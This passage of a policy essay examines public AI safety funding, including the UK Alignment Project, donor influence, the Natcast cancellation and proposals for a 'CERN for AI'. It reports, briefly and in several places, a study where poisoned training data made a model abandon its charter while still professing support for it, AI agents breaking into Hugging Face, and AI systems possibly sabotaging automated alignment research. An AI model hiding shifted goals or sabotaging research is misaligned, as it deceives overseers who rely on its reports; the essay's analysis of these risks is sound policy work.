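2. The team then trained it on 8,192 examples in which the charter and the most profitable choice agreed.
3. When the team tested it on cases where they conflicted, it followed the charter 90% of the time.
4. The team repeated the training, but replaced 164 of the examples, or 2%, with ones that favoured profit. The model now followed the charter 13% of the time.

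In conversation, the two versions expressed about the same enthusiasm for the charter, so a developer who only asked the model about its motives would have missed the change. Midtraining was also weak at teaching rules that never appeared in the examples. The largest model obeyed two such rules 53% of the time, compared with 19% without midtraining.

Baines and colleagues caution that companies may do midtraining differently, and a game about ships is very different from a commercial assistant. But they tested models of up to 110 billion weights, and developers can repeat the experiment with their own methods. A fund that counted only new techniques would have judged this project a failure.

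### Renewing or stopping

The second round that the UK government promised in February for the summer of 2026 has not opened. The institute has given no reason on its website, but the departure of Irving and his colleagues, who were among those running the fund, is unlikely to have helped.

Many of the one-year grants will therefore run out in early 2027 with no obvious further funding. Grantees can ask for more money, but the institute doesn't guarantee it, and people on short contracts start looking for jobs months before the end. It would be better for the institute to set aside money for renewals from the start and decide on each one two-thirds of the way through the grant, similar to Squires's staged funding at DARPA. A third of £27 million would have funded a second year for 20 projects.

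### Does company money compromise the fund?

OpenAI's £5.6 million is about a fifth of the Alignment Project's total funding, enough for 12 projects of average size. Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon also contribute. Capacity's *OpenAI and Microsoft boost UK AI Alignment Project* (2026) reported the news under a headline about digital sovereignty, a country's control over its own technology.

OpenAI says its money has no influence on the selection and only lets the fund support more of the projects that reviewers had already approved. Reviewers had assessed the proposals before OpenAI joined, which supports this claim. It is also reasonable for companies that create a risk to help pay for research on it.

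However, Anthropic and Amazon backed the fund from its launch, so the timing defence doesn't apply to them. The institute also lets each funder score applications by its own criteria, so a donor could in principle pass over a project that might embarrass it. Donors can also influence research without interfering, because officials may plan the next round around a donor's money and researchers may avoid subjects they think a donor would dislike. Nobody can count the proposals that researchers never wrote. Resolution's founders gave "We might need to yell" as part of their reason for not joining an AI company.

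Refusing company donations would not remove the problem. Stan (2026) argues in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* that independent scrutiny of AI is coming to depend on AI companies' share prices. When OpenAI's agents broke into the Hugging Face platform in July, OpenAI brought in the non-profit Redwood Research to help investigate. Stan identifies Redwood's main funder as the foundation Coefficient Giving, whose chief executive expects AI wealth to add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy if Anthropic and OpenAI go public.

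Company money seems acceptable in a public fund if the terms are stricter than the Alignment Project's. Donors should pay into a common pot before selection starts, and should not score applications. The fund should publish how much each donor gives. It should cap companies' combined share at perhaps a quarter, so that it can survive if they all leave. It should also count how many of its projects test donors' own models, because a number that stays near zero for several rounds is a sign that something is wrong.

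### Can a small field absorb much more?

Based on the Alignment Project's figures, funding all 101 shortlisted proposals at the average grant size would have cost about £45 million. So the fund could have grown by two-thirds without going outside its shortlist, and OpenAI's late donation went to proposals that reviewers had already approved. To spend more than £45 million, the fund would have had to make larger grants, find new applicants or lower its standard.

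Private funders have committed far more. Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* reports commitments to AI safety and security of $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and says over $1 billion is on track for 2026. Semafor's *Coefficient Giving's CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* reports that Redwood alone received $36 million in November 2025, about the size of the entire Alignment Project. Resolution's grant of $160 million is more than four times as large.

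Organisations can clearly spend this much, but the amount of good research may not rise in proportion. Coefficient Giving says there are more promising projects than people to work on them, and that its own staff shortage limits its grants. Its *2025 Letter from the CEO* says that a lack of talent and clear strategy also held back its early funding. Resolution, which offers pay well above academic levels, admits that its recruiting may worsen the shortage of experienced researchers. If the number of these researchers is fixed, some of the extra money only moves them between employers. Britain's institute has already lost several researchers this way.

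Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* describes one sensible safeguard. Coefficient Giving promised $108 million outright and made the other $52 million depend on hiring and computing needs. A public funder could do the same with any large award.

Public money is better spent on increasing the supply of researchers. The Alignment Project does little of this. It doesn't pay for training or for a full four-year PhD, and PhD students can't lead its projects unless their university employs them. Training can be cheap. In 2019 Coefficient Giving gave $250,000 to a students' side project that grew into MATS, now an established training programme for alignment researchers.

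A government is better placed than private funders to support students, because it has to plan for several possible futures and private funders in a hurry are already paying experienced researchers. A student who starts in 2027 will finish in about 2031, and many people in the field expect extremely capable AI before then. If they are right, the money would be better spent on experienced researchers now, although students do useful research before they graduate. The government should also ask applicants whether they have approached private funders, since a grant that only replaces Coefficient Giving's money funds no additional research.

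In 2026 the public fund skipped its second round while Coefficient Giving's spending nearly tripled, although public money ought to be steadier than private money. More private money may follow. KQED's *Anthropic's Record IPO Raises Hopes for a Charitable Windfall* reports that Anthropic has pledged 5% of its shares and that its seven co-founders say they will give away 80% of their equity.

### Does safety research speed up capabilities?

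Irving helped to establish *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, a standard alignment technique in which people compare a model's answers and developers train it towards the preferred ones. The technique also helped to turn language models into products that people wanted to use, which brought in the money for larger models. Critics of publicly funded alignment research worry about funding another technique with similar effects. The Alignment Project's grant to Silverstein and Ganguli could do so, because besides making training more predictable, they will test whether a change to the model's design can make training faster and improve performance.

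However, £450,000 is tiny compared with what developers spend on capabilities, and companies that sell models will probably never adopt a safety method that makes their models worse. Some overlap between safety and capabilities work is unavoidable, for example when developers train an assistant to follow instructions.

The risk varies with the type of work. Tests and monitoring find faults but usually add little to what a model can do, while new training methods can add a lot. Some research tries directly to separate the benefits from the risk. In *Announcing Safety Research Grants* (2026), the AI company Thinking Machines Lab (no relation to the 1980s computer maker) offers up to $50,000 in credits for work on open-weight models. One suggested project is to train a model in cyber defence while improving its skill at attacks as little as possible.

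Reviewers can ask whether a developer with no interest in safety would pay for the project anyway. If so, the project probably speeds up capabilities, and it doesn't need public money. Many proposals will mix safety and capabilities work. For the Stanford project, the fund could pay for the work on predictability and leave the work on speed to industry, as long as the team can separate them. The fund should also require a short pre-publication review, as Resolution plans to do, of results that could help attackers or greatly speed up training.

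### Other public schemes

No other public scheme is quite like the Alignment Project, and several are partners in it.

| Scheme | Money | How it works |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment Project (UK-led) | £27 million for 60 projects | Open competition, usually for a year |
| Challenge Fund (UK) | Up to £200,000 a project | Grants for AI security and misuse |
| Safeguarded AI (UK, ARIA) | £59 million when it began | Programme directors choose teams for one technical goal |
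| CIFAR's research programme (Canada) | C$165,000 a project for its four alignment grants | One year, with a possible second |
| Safe Learning-Enabled Systems (US, NSF) | $20 million planned in 2023 | Mostly university teams, with half the money from philanthropy |

CIFAR, the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research, runs the grants of Canada's AI safety institute. Brooks (2026), in *CIFAR commits $1M to global AI safety initiative*, reports that its four new awards are part of the Alignment Project and bring CIFAR's total to sixteen projects. One team is trying to estimate the likelihood of failures too rare for ordinary testing to detect. Canada's grants are small, but sharing a selection process with Britain saved it the cost of running its own. The possible second year of funding improves on the British terms.

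ARIA now runs a second programme, Scaling Trust, alongside Safeguarded AI. Private money has gone into public funds before. The NSF's partner in its scheme, for example, was Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving.

It is too early to rank these schemes by results, because most alignment grants are less than a year old. A fair comparison would need every scheme to keep the same records of who uses its results.

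### When AI systems do much of the research

AI systems can already do some alignment research. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), they worked on ten known faults that researchers could measure with public benchmarks or automated auditing tools. The 28 people in the comparison group each had at least a year of safety experience and a paper on the fault in question. The researchers caution that the results may not carry over to open-ended work that is hard to check.

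That is the work a public fund is most likely to support. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis et al., 2026) describes three ways that automated alignment research could fail. The AI systems might sabotage it. They might find no solution, in which case everyone would at least know that they had failed. Or the research might look convincing but contain systematic errors that neither people nor machines notice, so that developers wrongly believe their next system is safe. The paper concentrates on the third failure, which can happen even if the AI systems are trying to help.

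Resolution is betting on automation anyway, and expects to spend much of its money on tokens. Whether public grants should also move from salaries to computing depends on how long people take to check the results. Suppose an AI system can produce a small study for £500, a researcher costs £500 a day, and a grant is worth £450,000.

| Share spent on computing | Days to check one study | Studies produced | Studies checked |
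|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 3 | 225 | 225 |
| 50% | 3 | 450 | 150 |
| 50% | 1 | 450 | 450 |

Moving money to computing doubles the number of studies but cuts the number that get checked by a third. This is worthwhile only if checking also gets faster. A funder should ask applicants how long they take to check a result, and increase the share of funding for computing as that time falls.

Grants could pay for research on faster checking. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports no known published work on how people can oversee large volumes of AI-made code and experiments. Formal proofs are easier to check than some other work because a computer can verify every step, though a person still has to judge whether the theorem establishes anything useful about a real AI system. Resolution plans to combine theory with experiments so that it can use each to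 find mistakes in the other.

The funder needs its own checks too. It could have another team repeat a random sample of a grantee's results from the original records. If 5% of 200 results are wrong, a sample of 20 has about a two-in-three chance of including at least one error. This works for scattered mistakes, but not if the AI system made the same subtle mistake in all 200 results and the second team, perhaps using the same model, makes it too.

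To find out how often checkers miss errors, the funder could slip, say, 20 deliberately flawed studies into the pile and count how many they catch. If they catch 14, then perhaps 30% of similar errors are getting through, and the fund should interpret the other results with that in mind. Teams should also disclose which models did which parts of the work, as Baines and colleagues did, so that if a model later turns out to have a consistent fault, the funder knows which results to check again.

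## Choosing a legal form that survives a change of government: the National Semiconductor Technology Center

The Alignment Project's second round has not opened, but governments also end programmes deliberately, often after an election. A programme's legal form affects how easily they can end it. The costliest recent example is Natcast, the non-profit chosen to run the National Semiconductor Technology Center, a planned American successor to SEMATECH. In January 2025 Natcast signed an agreement with the US Commerce Department for up to $7.4 billion. On 25 August, under a new president, the department declared the agreement void.

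### How the Commerce Department set up Natcast

The CHIPS Act of 2022 provided $11 billion for semiconductor research. Congress told the Commerce Department to establish the National Semiconductor Technology Center (NSTC) as a consortium with private companies, but did not specify who should operate it. The chip industry wanted a neutral operator, and officials wanted one that could outlast the first five years of funding. *How to Make the NSTC a Moonshot Success* (2024), a proposal from the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, advised the centre to spend public money on buildings and equipment first and to rely more on members' fees later.

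The model for the National Semiconductor Technology Center was Imec, the Belgian research institute. Zhang (2025) reports in *Trump Administration Overhauls CHIPS R&D Plans* that Imec depended entirely on government money when it began in 1984, and that by 2024 industry supplied 75% of its budget.

SEMATECH's member companies had founded it themselves. Natcast had no such founders, so the department arranged for some:

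1. In April 2023 it invited nominations for a selection committee, and then picked five people.
2. The committee chose trustees for the new non-profit.
3. The department gave the trustees a 249-page guidebook with draft bylaws and a certificate of incorporation that was almost ready to file.
4. In October 2023 the trustees registered the company in Delaware.
5. On 16 January 2025, four days before President Trump took office, Natcast and the department signed a ten-year agreement.

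According to Manufacturing Dive, $6.3 billion of the money was for the centre and $1.1 billion was for a chip packaging facility in Arizona. The department had to pay in advance, every year and whenever Natcast reached certain milestones. US agencies can normally end a contract whenever they choose, but the department could end this agreement only for certain reasons.

### The legal argument

The department relied on the Government Corporation Control Act of 1945. Before then, agencies had been setting up companies under state law and spending federal money through them, which made the spending hard for Congress to supervise. The act lets an agency create a corporation to do its work only if a law specifically authorises it. The Justice Department's lawyers applied this rule to Natcast in the Office of Legal Counsel's *Whether the Creation of Natcast Violates the Government Corporation Control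 Act* (2025):

- **Congress had not authorised a corporation.** It told the Commerce Department to establish a centre, not a company. Elsewhere in the same legislation it explicitly ordered the Secretary of Energy to create a non-profit foundation.
- **The department had created Natcast.** It picked the people who picked the trustees, and Natcast's bylaws closely followed the department's draft. An agency can't avoid the act by having private citizens sign the papers.
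- **Natcast was doing the department's work.** Its only job was to spend federal money on a task that Congress had given the department, and it had no private money when it started.

The second point is the most debatable. The same office had told the Commerce Department informally that the plan was legal, although it warned that the question was close and the risk significant. That advice drew on a 2006 opinion about a foundation that would spend money from a trade settlement with Canada. US officials were to choose a group, which would then choose the foundation's directors, and the office thought this probably didn't count as creating the foundation. In 2025 the office withdrew both the advice and that part of the opinion.

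The office works for the administration that wanted to close Natcast, so its change of mind deserves some suspicion. But its argument is plausible, since Congress's own auditors concluded in 1998 that an agency could not get round the act by having another organisation do the incorporating. The Biden administration risked $7.4 billion on a close legal question that Congress could have settled with one sentence in the CHIPS Act.

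The Office of Legal Counsel also noted a problem for anyone who copies Natcast's design. If the department kept close control of the company, it might break the 1945 act in another way. If it gave up control, it might be handing government power to a private body, which the Constitution limits. The people involved already disagreed about how much control the department had. A former trustee complained to Zhang that it could veto every programme, while officials in both administrations thought it had too little.

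### The charges of favouritism

In his letter ending the agreement, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick (2025) accused the Biden administration of filling Natcast with its own people. Most of the executives and many trustees had worked for the department or sat on a committee that advised it. He also called Natcast a "slush fund" and a "fake department" (Washington Examiner, *Lutnick announces $7.4 billion in cuts to Biden-era CHIPS funding dispenser*, 2025).

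One of the appointments was a mistake. According to the Office of Legal Counsel, an adviser to the previous Commerce Secretary helped write the plan for the centre and choose the selection committee, which then made the adviser a trustee. However qualified the adviser was, this was bound to look bad to the next administration.

The slush fund charge is much weaker. Lutnick listed people's former jobs but gave no example of Natcast misspending money. Many of its leaders had spent decades in the industry. The chief executive, Deirdre Hanford, had been an executive at the chip design company Synopsys for over 36 years, and one trustee had run Intel. According to the news site Workshift, Natcast told its members that its trustees were unpaid and that the department reviewed its work weekly and approved its budget. The department's oversight answered the charge that nobody was supervising Natcast,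 but it also made Natcast look more like the unauthorised agency the lawyers described.

The department could have replaced the trustees or asked Congress to authorise the company. Lopez (2026) reports in the New York Times article *Trump Killed an Effort to Secure Our Technological Future* that some Republicans thought Natcast had favoured Arizona, a swing state, over Texas when it chose a site. But Republican officials in Congress conceded that such complaints called for reform rather than closure.

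### What happened to the money, the buildings and the members

Natcast had about two weeks' notice. It laid off its staff in September 2025 and published a list of the tools and plans it had built, offering them to the department and anyone else who wanted them (Natcast, 2025). The table draws on GAO's *Semiconductors* (2026), Zhang, and Daniel Goetzel, who worked on the plans for the investment fund.

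| Part of the centre | Plan | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Albany, New York | $825 million for a laboratory with machines that print very fine chip patterns | Opened in July 2025, then lost its federal funding |
| Arizona | A building for making and packaging prototype chips | Cancelled after a large team had started designing it |
| California | A centre for chip design and meetings | Cancelled, which put at least $25 million of state money at risk |
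| Training | $11.5 million for seven institutions | Cancelled |
| Investment fund | About $500 million for start-ups | Replaced by direct government investments in companies |

About 200 companies and academic institutions had joined Natcast. A former Commerce official told Zhang that many would probably not engage with a replacement after spending years on the first attempt.

The department recovered most of what it had paid, but GAO found that $64.1 million had already been spent on expenses such as leases, and that the change of plan set the programme back at least two years. By July 2026, four years after Congress provided the $11 billion, the department had spent about 5% of it.

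Since September 2025 the department has invited companies to apply directly for at least $10 million each, usually in return for shares or some other payment to the government. It has made three awards totalling $900 million and announced preliminary awards of about $2 billion for quantum computing. In July 2026 it signed letters of intent with seven more companies for up to $874 million, according to TrendForce's *AI-Related Industries to Contribute More Than Half of Singapore's Economic Growth*. These investments may produce good technology, but they don't give rival companies and universities a shared place to work.

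The centre still exists on paper. In April 2026 the department released a new charter under which NIST, the standards agency, runs it. DLA Piper's *CHIPS R&D Office reshapes pathways for semiconductor R&D and investment* (2026) notes that the charter sets no milestones and creates no governing bodies. In May, officials told GAO that they had not yet contacted the Defense Department, the Energy Department or the NSF, all of which are supposed to be members.

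A sounder legal form might not have saved the original plan. Officials told GAO that they changed course to match the new administration's priorities. They also cancelled or paused ordinary awards for chip-packaging research, which did not involve Natcast. In April 2025 NIST told ten centres that advise small manufacturers that it would not renew their funding, a decision two Democratic senators criticised in a letter to GAO (Peters and Cantwell, 2025). The legal flaw mainly made it easier to cancel a ten-year agreement at once.

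The CHIPS Act's subsidies for factories fared much better. By April 2026 the department had paid out $13.1 billion, although it renegotiated many of the agreements and took a 9.9% stake in Intel. Unlike Natcast, the subsidised companies had their own money in the projects and were building something the administration wanted.

### Edinburgh's computer and the two AI safety institutes

Britain cancelled and then restored a large computing project within a year. In October 2023 the Conservative government chose Edinburgh as the site of the country's first exascale computer. Labour won the July 2024 election and in August dropped £800 million for the machine and £500 million for the AI Research Resource. Ministers said their predecessors had promised the money without budgeting for it. The University of Edinburgh had already spent £31 million on a building. In June 2025 the Labour government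 promised up to £750 million for a new supercomputer there.

Edinburgh's plan was easy to revive because the university still had the building and a team that had run national supercomputers for decades. Natcast's staff, by contrast, had no parent organisation to return to. Isambard-AI in Bristol, which was already under construction in August 2024, went ahead without interruption. A new government can more easily cancel a project that has only been promised, since cancelling a half-built machine saves much less money.

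The American and British AI safety institutes both survived a change of government, but with new names and remits. The British institute began under the Conservatives and continued under Labour. In February 2025 ministers renamed it the AI Security Institute and said it would concentrate on threats such as cyberattacks, weapons and crime rather than bias or freedom of speech. Five months later it expanded its work on alignment by launching the Alignment Project.

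The US institute was less secure. In early 2025 the Commerce Department was considering cuts that could affect NIST's AI safety staff, according to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Industry Coalition Urges Commerce Secretary Lutnick to Prioritize Funding NIST Cyber Efforts*. In June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. It still tests models for risks such as help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, but it now also assesses foreign AI systems and opposes foreign regulation that the administration considers burdensome. Neither government needed a new law to change its institute, which made both institutes easy to redirect and may also be why nobody abolished them.

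### Six legal forms

A public AI safety programme could take any of the forms below. The ratings are rough because most rest on only one or two cases.

| Form | Speed of hiring | Pay | Protection from cancellation | Accountability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office inside an agency | Fast if ministers allow exceptions | Limited | Weak | Strong |
| Statutory body | Slow to start, then fast | Flexible | Fairly strong | Depends on the law |
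| Federally funded research centre | Moderate | Flexible | Moderate | Fairly strong |
| University-run centre | Moderate | Limited | Moderate | Moderate |
| Independent non-profit | Fast | High | Weak if government is the only funder | Weak |
| Treaty body | Very slow to start | High | Strong | Weak |

Britain's institute is an office inside an agency. It grew quickly, partly because it could offer some technical staff about £145,000, far more than most civil servants earn. Most US federal employees can't earn more than about $200,000. Such offices are easy to weaken. A former official told Zhang that nearly everyone at the Commerce Department who oversaw the semiconductor centre left in 2025, even before the department dropped Natcast. But auditors can examine an office's records, and legislators can question the minister in charge.

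**Statutory body.** Parliament creates this kind of organisation by law. ARIA, which runs Safeguarded AI, took almost two years from its announcement in 2021 to its formal launch, but it can set its own pay, and ministers can't dissolve it for ten years, though they still control its budget. Statutory status is less secure in the US than it seems. Congress created the US Institute of Peace as an independent corporation in 1984, yet in March 2025 the Trump administration removed most of its board and dismissed nearly all its staff. A judge ruled in May that this was illegal, but an appeals court suspended the ruling in June.

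A **federally funded research centre** is an American legal form in which an outside organisation runs a centre for an agency under a contract of up to five years, which the agency can renew after a review. The operator sets the salaries. If the agency picks an existing operator, it also avoids creating a corporation, the step that caused Natcast's legal problem.

Such contracts can last for decades, but they don't guarantee that a centre will survive. The University Corporation for Atmospheric Research (UCAR), a consortium of 129 universities, has run a national climate and weather centre for the NSF since 1960. In December 2025 the White House budget director announced that the government would break the centre up. UCAR sued the NSF and other agencies in March 2026, which an office inside the NSF could not have done (UCAR, 2026). It claims that they were retaliating against it (Civil Rights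 Litigation Clearinghouse, *University Corporation for Atmospheric Research v. National Science Foundation*).

**University-run centre.** MOSIS outlasted DARPA's interest in it, and Edinburgh kept its computing team together after the cancellation. Universities can also move staff between projects when a grant ends. But they pay much less than AI companies, and few have secure laboratories for dangerous research. Governments can also put pressure on the whole university. In 2025 the Trump administration froze more than $2 billion in grants to Harvard, until a judge ruled the freeze illegal.

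An independent non-profit can raise money quickly and pay well, as Resolution has. Imec has lasted 40 years by earning most of its income from industry. Natcast depended on one funder, so it closed when it lost that funder. Although Natcast was independent, people involved told Lopez that bureaucracy had slowed it too much.

A **treaty body** can't properly start until governments have negotiated and ratified a treaty, which often takes years. After that, no single government can close it. The United States left the World Health Organization in January 2026, for example, and the organisation carried on, though it had to cut its planned two-year budget by about a fifth. Staff often pay no national income tax. Voters have little influence because their government has only one vote among many.

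### Protection from politics and protection from correction

A rule that makes good programmes hard to cancel also protects bad ones. Lutnick objected that the Natcast agreement would tie future administrations' hands, as it was meant to. If Natcast had been as corrupt as he claimed, the department would have had to keep paying it, perhaps until it could prove misconduct. Signing a ten-year agreement four days before a new president takes office is also hard to justify when voters have just chosen someone with different priorities.

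Strategic Computing suffered from budget cuts, while Japan's Fifth Generation project had steadier support but kept to its special-purpose computers for too long. Before Natcast closed, Rebuilding.tech's *Reforming the National Semiconductor Technology Center* identified a related problem in the centre's cautious, consensus-driven approach. It proposes a longer commitment from Congress and changes to the way the centre works.

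It helps to treat changing a programme and closing it as separate decisions. Ministers should be able to change its broad priorities every year or two, explaining their reasons publicly, while scientists decide which projects to fund. Closing it should take longer. The law could require an outside review and a year's notice, except in cases of fraud or a serious security failure. The programme should also end after, say, seven years unless legislators vote to renew it, so that a poor one doesn't continue just because nobody wants the trouble of closing it.

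The programme can protect researchers' existing grants for less money than it would need to protect its own future. If it awards £30 million of two-year grants every year and pays them out evenly, it owes about £30 million on existing grants at any time. A reserve of one year's budget would therefore let every project finish even if the government stopped all new funding. The government would have to place the reserve with a trustee or another body that it could not simply order to return the money.

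Private money is the usual protection against political change, and Goetzel advises founders to build something that private funders would support if the government withdrew. But in AI safety the richest private funders are AI companies and their shareholders, so a programme that relied on them could survive an election and still lose its independence. Foreign governments and universities are safer partners, even if they contribute less. The Alignment Project already has a partner in Canada.

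Different kinds of work suit different legal forms. Testing that needs classified information about weapons belongs in a government office, despite the weak protection against a change of government, because ministers have to control the secrets. Long-term alignment research would do better in a statutory body, or in a research centre with an experienced operator. If each organisation is large enough to work without the other, a new government that closes one won't end the whole effort. A country that can't pass a new law soon could start with an existing university and move the work later.

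The people who design the programme should not become its trustees, and the trustees should be acceptable to more than one political party. The programme should also start early in a government's term. Natcast signed its main agreement 29 months after the CHIPS Act became law, so it had spent and built little when the administration changed. An AI safety programme can move faster because much of its work needs no new buildings. It should publish its tests, code and data as it goes, except where they would help attackers, so that others can continue the work if the programme closes.

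## Judging a proposal: a CERN for AI and a Manhattan Project for AI safety

Many proposals for public AI research borrow the name of a famous project, but the name is a poor guide to the design. GCSP, a security policy centre in Geneva, traces "CERN for AI" to a 2017 conference speech by the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus. *A CERN for AI is a distraction*, a post on the forum LessWrong, cites a count of 14 prominent proposals that use the label, ranging from an institute that tests models to a project that builds them. The blueprint in Centre for Future Generations' *Building CERN for AI* is modelled on an agency like DARPA, which has little in common with CERN. Koukoulopoulos's *A CERN for AI-assisted science?* (2026) uses the name in discussing how scientists should respond to AI that solves famous mathematical problems.

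The earlier programmes suggest six questions that an official can ask about any of these plans.

| Question | Where it comes from | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| Are the components in hand? | Japan's Fifth Generation project developed processors, a language and an operating system together | Several parts that nobody has built yet, all due at once |
| Who would do the work anyway? | SEMATECH's members may have cut their own research | Companies already spend heavily on the subject |
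| What will rivals share? | SEMATECH's members would not pool their manufacturing methods | The plan depends on secrets that win customers |
| Who decides, and for how long? | DARPA had six directors in ten years, and Natcast lost its only funder | No named decision-maker, or one whom a new minister can easily remove |
| What would show failure? | Strategic Computing drifted from machine intelligence to speed, and nobody reviewed it | A goal that can change without an announcement |
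| What happens at the end? | Alvey made nobody responsible for turning results into products | Nobody has agreed to take over the results, staff or machines |

It is best to ask them about each part of a proposal separately, because one plan can combine a building that engineers could start tomorrow with a problem that nobody knows how to solve. The answers lead to different decisions:

- If a component is missing, pay for it in stages, starting with small grants.
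- If companies would do the work anyway, don't fund it.
- If rivals won't share what the plan needs, change the subject or use the law.
- If control, signs of failure or the ending are unclear, send the proposal back for redrafting and hold the money until the founding documents settle them.

### The two proposals

CERN is the laboratory near Geneva where European countries jointly pay for particle accelerators. Miles Brundage, in *My recent lecture at Berkeley*, proposes a civilian AI project in which a small but growing group of companies and countries would:

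1. design and build highly secure chips and data centres
2. work together on AI safety, and agree on a plan for safely building AI far more capable than people
3. pool computing, staff and methods to build it
4. give the rest of the world access, perhaps through weaker versions

Brundage, who used to work at OpenAI, gives three reasons. Everyone would bear the risk of such a system, so it should not answer only to shareholders or to one country. The best security and safety experts are scattered, and each helps only one project. And a single project with a big lead could slow down when it found a safety problem. He isn't certain this is the right plan, but thinks it deserves serious study.

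The Manhattan Project was the secret American wartime programme that built the atomic bomb. Samuel Hammond's *A Manhattan Project for AI Safety* (2023), published by the Foundation for American Innovation, a Washington think tank, proposes that the US government compel the leading AI companies to disclose their plans in confidence and do safety research together, under the Energy Department or the standards agency NIST. The government would also build data centres with no connection to outside networks, let academics study large models there, and train models for its own use.

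Hammond would sort AI development into three tiers, like those for biology laboratories. Companies could carry on freely with low-risk work. For models somewhat more powerful than GPT-4, they would have to accept audits and keep the weights secret. The riskiest training would happen only in government data centres. He also wants the government to train models too expensive for any company, including some deliberately trained to behave badly, so that people can see dangers years before such models reach the market.

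### What engineers could build now

Brundage's secure data centres need a lot of engineering but no scientific breakthrough. When he wrote, the biggest AI data centres were not very secure, and the secure government ones were small. Some chips had protected areas that hide data from intruders, but these were too small to hold a full-sized model. A project could start with existing chips in secure buildings and change the chips later, which would follow Squires's rule of introducing one new component at a time.

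The third step is harder because nobody knows how to control an AI system far more capable than its developers. Brundage accepts this and puts the safety work first. But he expects the steps to overlap, and his plan doesn't stop companies from improving their models during the first two. The members could therefore develop very capable AI before they finish the safety plan. The founding agreement should list the results they need before pooling anything to build stronger models.

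Most of the components Hammond proposes already exist. The Energy Department runs classified supercomputers, and the National Deep Inference Fabric lets outsiders study open-weight models. His tiers are harder to define. He suggests a limit on training compute, and notes that it would have to fall as methods improved. If the compute needed to reach a given ability halved each year, a limit just low enough to cover a dangerous model in 2023 would have to be an eighth as high by 2026 to cover an equally capable one.

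A fixed rule for the middle tier would already be out of date. Several open-weight models are now better than GPT-4, and much academic safety research depends on them. If officials had written Hammond's 2023 example into law and never updated it, they would have banned the publication of these models. Hammond did want the tiers to stay adjustable, so the agency would need the power to change them quickly and a duty to explain each change.

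### What companies would do without public money

Companies are already trying to build more capable AI as fast as they can, so public money would add little to Brundage's third step. He wants to merge the projects because of the lead this would create. An assessor should therefore ask how much of the world's frontier computing the merged project would control, since one strong company outside it could restart the race.

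Public money would make more difference to the secure data centres. A single company has little bargaining power over chipmakers when every developer is queuing for chips, but a group of governments and companies could insist on better security features. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) cites a RAND study that found companies may be unable to protect their models from determined states without government help.

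Companies have almost no commercial reason to train a deliberately bad model, or one that performs worse but is easier to interpret. Hammond's case for publicly funding such models is good, although some of the gap has closed since 2023. The computing service he proposes for government departments is ordinary purchasing, and its cost should not count as spending on safety research. He saw that a large project could crowd out existing alignment groups, and wanted them to have a big say in its research or even to run it.

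*A CERN for AI is a distraction* objects more broadly that AI safety is held back mainly by a lack of enforcement and political will, not a lack of research. It argues that governments should first agree on red lines and then set up inspections like those of the International Atomic Energy Agency. If that is right, neither proposal is the best use of political effort. But inspectors would need tests that work and a way to examine a model without exposing it to theft. Brundage lists such verification among the unsolved problems, so some of the research would be useful under either approach.

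### What rivals would share

Brundage would have companies start small. Company A commits 1% of its compute, company B matches it, A raises its share to 3%, and so on, so that nobody takes a large risk at once. Companies could also sign agreements that take effect only when enough others have signed. Even the first stage could be larger than a public supercomputer. If a company had a million GPUs, 1% would be 10,000, nearly twice as many as Britain's Isambard-AI has.

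This method works for computing because a company can take its GPUs back if the others stop contributing, but it doesn't work for training methods because a company can't make a rival's engineers forget them. Brundage would divide the secrets among separate teams, mainly to limit leaks, but he admits that too much division could make outsiders distrust the project. SEMATECH's members guarded their methods even when offered public money. *A CERN for AI is a distraction* argues that merging rival AI companies would be far harder than creating a new institution.

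Governments would also be reluctant to contribute. Frazier (2024), in *Prioritizing International AI Research, Not Regulation*, argues that CERN's founders had advantages that a CERN for AI would lack. They were about a dozen European countries with similar values, and they agreed on the laboratory's purpose and ruled out military work. Several closed their own physics laboratories and sent the money and staff to CERN. They also accepted that CERN might not spend their contributions in their own countries. Few governments would do the same for a technology they expect to strengthen their armies and economies.

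Frazier thinks a body like the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) is more realistic. The IPCC's experts assess published research and produce reports that governments approve, so members don't have to pool anything valuable. The International AI Safety Report already does something similar. But the IPCC takes six or seven years to complete each assessment and relies on volunteers, and Frazier says AI would need faster reports and more money. Such a body also couldn't run experiments on unpublished models. Brundage replies to doubts like Frazier's that a few companies and countries could still achieve a lot on security. This is true of the data centres, but not of the combined project to build stronger AI.

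Hammond's proposal would avoid the problem by compelling companies to take part. Compulsion can make a company hand over documents or submit a model for testing, but it is less likely to make the company send its best people. Even MCC, a voluntary consortium, found that many of the researchers its members offered were not good enough. The legal basis is also uncertain. Hastings-Woodhouse points to the Defense Production Act, which lets the president compel companies to accept some defence contracts, but says experts disagree about whether it would cover forced participation.

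In *An International Consortium for Evaluations of Societal-Scale Risks from Advanced AI*, Gruetzemacher, Chan, Frazier and colleagues (2023) propose a narrower, less demanding plan. Their consortium would bring together AI developers and independent testers and coordinate their tests. Like SEMATECH's equipment projects, it would let companies work on something they all need without showing each other how they make their products.

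### Who would be in charge

Brundage wants to concentrate the technology while sharing decisions about it widely. The public and governments would help set the rules for the AI's behaviour, important decisions would need approval from many parties, and randomly chosen people might make some of them. He warns that a member with a secret project of its own could use its vote to cause delays. He leaves open whether the organisation would be a treaty body, an agency or a non-profit, a choice that affects how easily a government can close it.

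CERN's rules would solve some of these problems. Each member state has one vote, however much it pays, and the director-general usually serves a single five-year term, with a successor appointed a year early. At DARPA's computing office, the overlap between directors was two months. Chatham House, a London think tank, argues that the treaty behind CERN protects it from political pressure better than any national laboratory. But in a project with 25 member states, as CERN has, the United States would hold 4% of the votes, which it would probably not accept if the project relied mostly on American companies and chips.

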